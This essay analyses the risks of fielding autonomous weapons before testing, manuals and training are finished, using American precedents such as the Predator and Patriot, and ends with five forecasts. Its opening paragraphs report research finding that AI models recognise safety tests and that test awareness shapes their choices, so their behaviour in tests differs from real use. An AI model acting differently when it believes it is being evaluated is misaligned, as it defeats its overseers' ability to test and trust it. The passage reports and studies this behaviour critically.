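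In separate tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that every model it tried could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. A model that recognises a test may not act on that knowledge, but some figures from Anthropic come closer to showing that models do. Its researchers looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) gives these numbers and criticises Anthropic for offering little estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

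A model may behave better in a test than in later use, which is the natural fear, or it may behave worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A test could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, which would still be a problem for a military tester, who needs to know how the system will behave in war.

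How far this applies to weapons depends on the software. The general-purpose models that reportedly helped choose targets in Iran could plausibly recognise a test. A small program that only picks out tanks in a drone's camera image is much less likely to recognise one, but it may still perform better on a tidy test range than on a battlefield.

Human crews have had the same advantage. Government auditors found that threats in Aegis tests came from predictable directions, and that aircraft leaving the area warned crews that something was about to happen. Testers could solve that problem by making the trials less predictable, but it is harder to fix when the system under test can detect clues that the testers have not noticed.

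### Remote control, autonomy and the existing policy

The simplest objection to using the drone record as a guide is that the Predator was a remotely piloted aircraft. It crashed because of problems with its engines, consoles and checklists, and its crews' worst errors came from human expectations. That record does not show how software will behave when it chooses a target. It could even support the case for autonomy, since fatigue and eagerness to shoot do not affect software.

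No one can predict from the Predator's history how often a drone will confuse a bus with a tank. The record is better evidence about whether institutions finish the manual, train the crew and correct the faults that testers report. The Patriot was far more automated than the Predator, and the Army still left similar gaps.

A better objection is that the Pentagon now has a policy specifically for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. If officials follow it, the military should be better prepared to field the most sensitive of these weapons than it was to field drones.

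But Hawley says the Patriot and other automated air defences had operated for about 20 years under a similar policy, which required "positive human control". Nobody defined the term clearly, and in Hawley's experience the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used these systems. Officials could claim to have met it by putting "a warm body" at the controls. The 2023 directive is much more specific, so it should do better, but it has exemptions and the Pentagon is supposed to be rewriting it.

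### What SWORDS and the falling crash rate show

SWORDS, a remotely operated machine gun, is the best counterexample to the argument from precedent, because commanders held it back even after long safety testing. A military that was this careful with SWORDS might be at least as careful with an autonomous machine gun.

SWORDS might have shot the Army's own soldiers, so the Army had good reason to be careful with it. The Patriot also endangered the Army's own side, but that did not prevent the Patriot shootings. The difference may be that a soldier could do the same job as SWORDS, while commanders could not stop a ballistic missile without the Patriot. Commanders will probably be most cautious with the autonomous weapons they need least.

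The Predator's falling crash rate is another reason for optimism. Crews and engineers learned from heavy use, including things they could not have learned on a test range. AI weapons might improve faster, because engineers can send a correction to every copy.

Learning of this kind works well when failures are obvious. A crashed Predator is hard to miss, but a wrong target can go unnoticed, especially if nobody visits the site afterwards. Some systems are also rarely used in combat for years. Patriot crews gained confidence in their system from the 1991 Gulf War and had few real engagements before 2003 to correct it. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had improved its training and now accepted that the system could be wrong, but that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events didn't follow the test script.

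Some officers would add that forces can only learn doctrine by using a weapon, as drone crews did, and that a detailed manual written before then may be mostly guesswork. Hawley accepts much of this. Users often have to find out how best to use an automated system, and designers usually have to work out by trial and error how people and machines should share a task.

The need to learn by doing is a strong argument against demanding a perfect manual before fielding, but a weaker excuse for having no manual, because experts can foresee some errors. Hawley says that researchers are very good at predicting what kinds of errors will happen, though bad at predicting when and how many. A short early manual could cover the foreseeable errors, and officers could revise it as they learned more. Learning by doing cannot justify leaving the Predator's manuals unrevised for years.

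### The cost of waiting

Delay can kill people too. Had the Army kept the Patriot at home until every fault was fixed, some of the nine Iraqi missiles might have hit allied troops. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriots to fire only with its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley thinks the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriots were defending.

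Delays in updating doctrine would do more harm in a war against an equal enemy, which, unlike the Iraqi insurgents, might be able to sink a fleet in the meantime. China could launch far more missiles and drones than Iraq did, and human operators might be unable to keep up. Hawley, who is not an enthusiast for automation, says that defending against a mass missile attack clearly requires a high level of it, and that crews who trust the system too little can also fail.

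This is the strongest reason not to copy peacetime rules into a war, but it applies only to checks that delay a weapon. The Army had 12 years after the first Gulf War to train its crews better and repair the identification equipment, and doing so would not have kept any battery out of Iraq. Updating the Predator manuals would not have grounded any aircraft either, if the services had assigned people to do it.

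Some checks, such as a long field trial of a new model, may take more time than commanders have. In those cases, officials could field the weapon for limited uses while the trials continued, for example against missiles over open sea but not against vehicles in a town. Wood and Hamilton warn that many rules that look unnecessary were written after fatal accidents, so it would be sensible to find out why a rule exists before dropping it.

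### One country, and mostly its failures

The weakest point of the argument is the sample. Drones, ground robots and Patriots are not three independent trials, because one country fought in Iraq and Afghanistan at the same time, and the same Pentagon offices and habits shaped most of the cases. The enemy also had no effective air force for most of that period, which made it easier to fly a half-finished drone.

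The sources also overrepresent problems. GAO and accident boards write about what went wrong, and few people publish long studies of manuals that arrived on time. Adding Ding's cases extends the period covered, but they are all American, and three of the four were chosen from well-known accidents. Ding would have preferred to include other countries but lacked the same access to interviews and archives there.

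So the record supports a modest expectation that testing, manuals and training will lag behind fielding unless somebody has both the power and the staff to prevent it. It cannot provide a probability that a given weapon will fail, but readers can at least check the expectation against what happens next.

### Five forecasts

The odds below are rough judgements based on the American record. The forecasts about testing and manuals matter most, and if both turn out wrong, the argument from precedent will be much weaker. The forecast about legal review tests whether the record can also predict which checks will hold.

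1. **Legal review survives.** If the Pentagon publishes a new Directive 3000.09 by the end of 2027, it will still require a legal review of every autonomous weapon before fielding (90 percent). A published version without that requirement would count against the forecast.
2. **Testing comes late.** By 31 March 2028, the Pentagon's test office or GAO will publicly identify at least one autonomous weapon or AI targeting tool that American forces used in operations before independent operational testing was complete (80 percent). A report showing that testers had finished with every such system would count against this, and so would silence, even though a smaller test office might have less to say.
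3. **The joint manual is missing.** When the Autonomous Warfare Command declares initial operating capability, planned for 1 October 2027, the services will not have an approved joint tactics manual for autonomous weapons (75 percent). A manual with an earlier approval date would prove this wrong. If the command has made no declaration by the end of 2028, the forecast lapses.
4. **Some operators deploy half-trained.** By the end of 2029, GAO or the Pentagon's inspector general will report that at least one unit deployed with operators of autonomous systems who had not finished their required training (75 percent). An audit that found training complete in all the deployed units it examined would count against it, as would the absence of any such finding by the deadline.
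5. **Someone already knew about the fault.** Suppose that by the end of 2030 an official inquiry publicly finds that an American autonomous weapon or AI targeting tool contributed to the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. The first such inquiry will show that testers, engineers or operators had noticed the fault beforehand (65 percent). An inquiry that traced the deaths to a fault nobody had seen would count against this.
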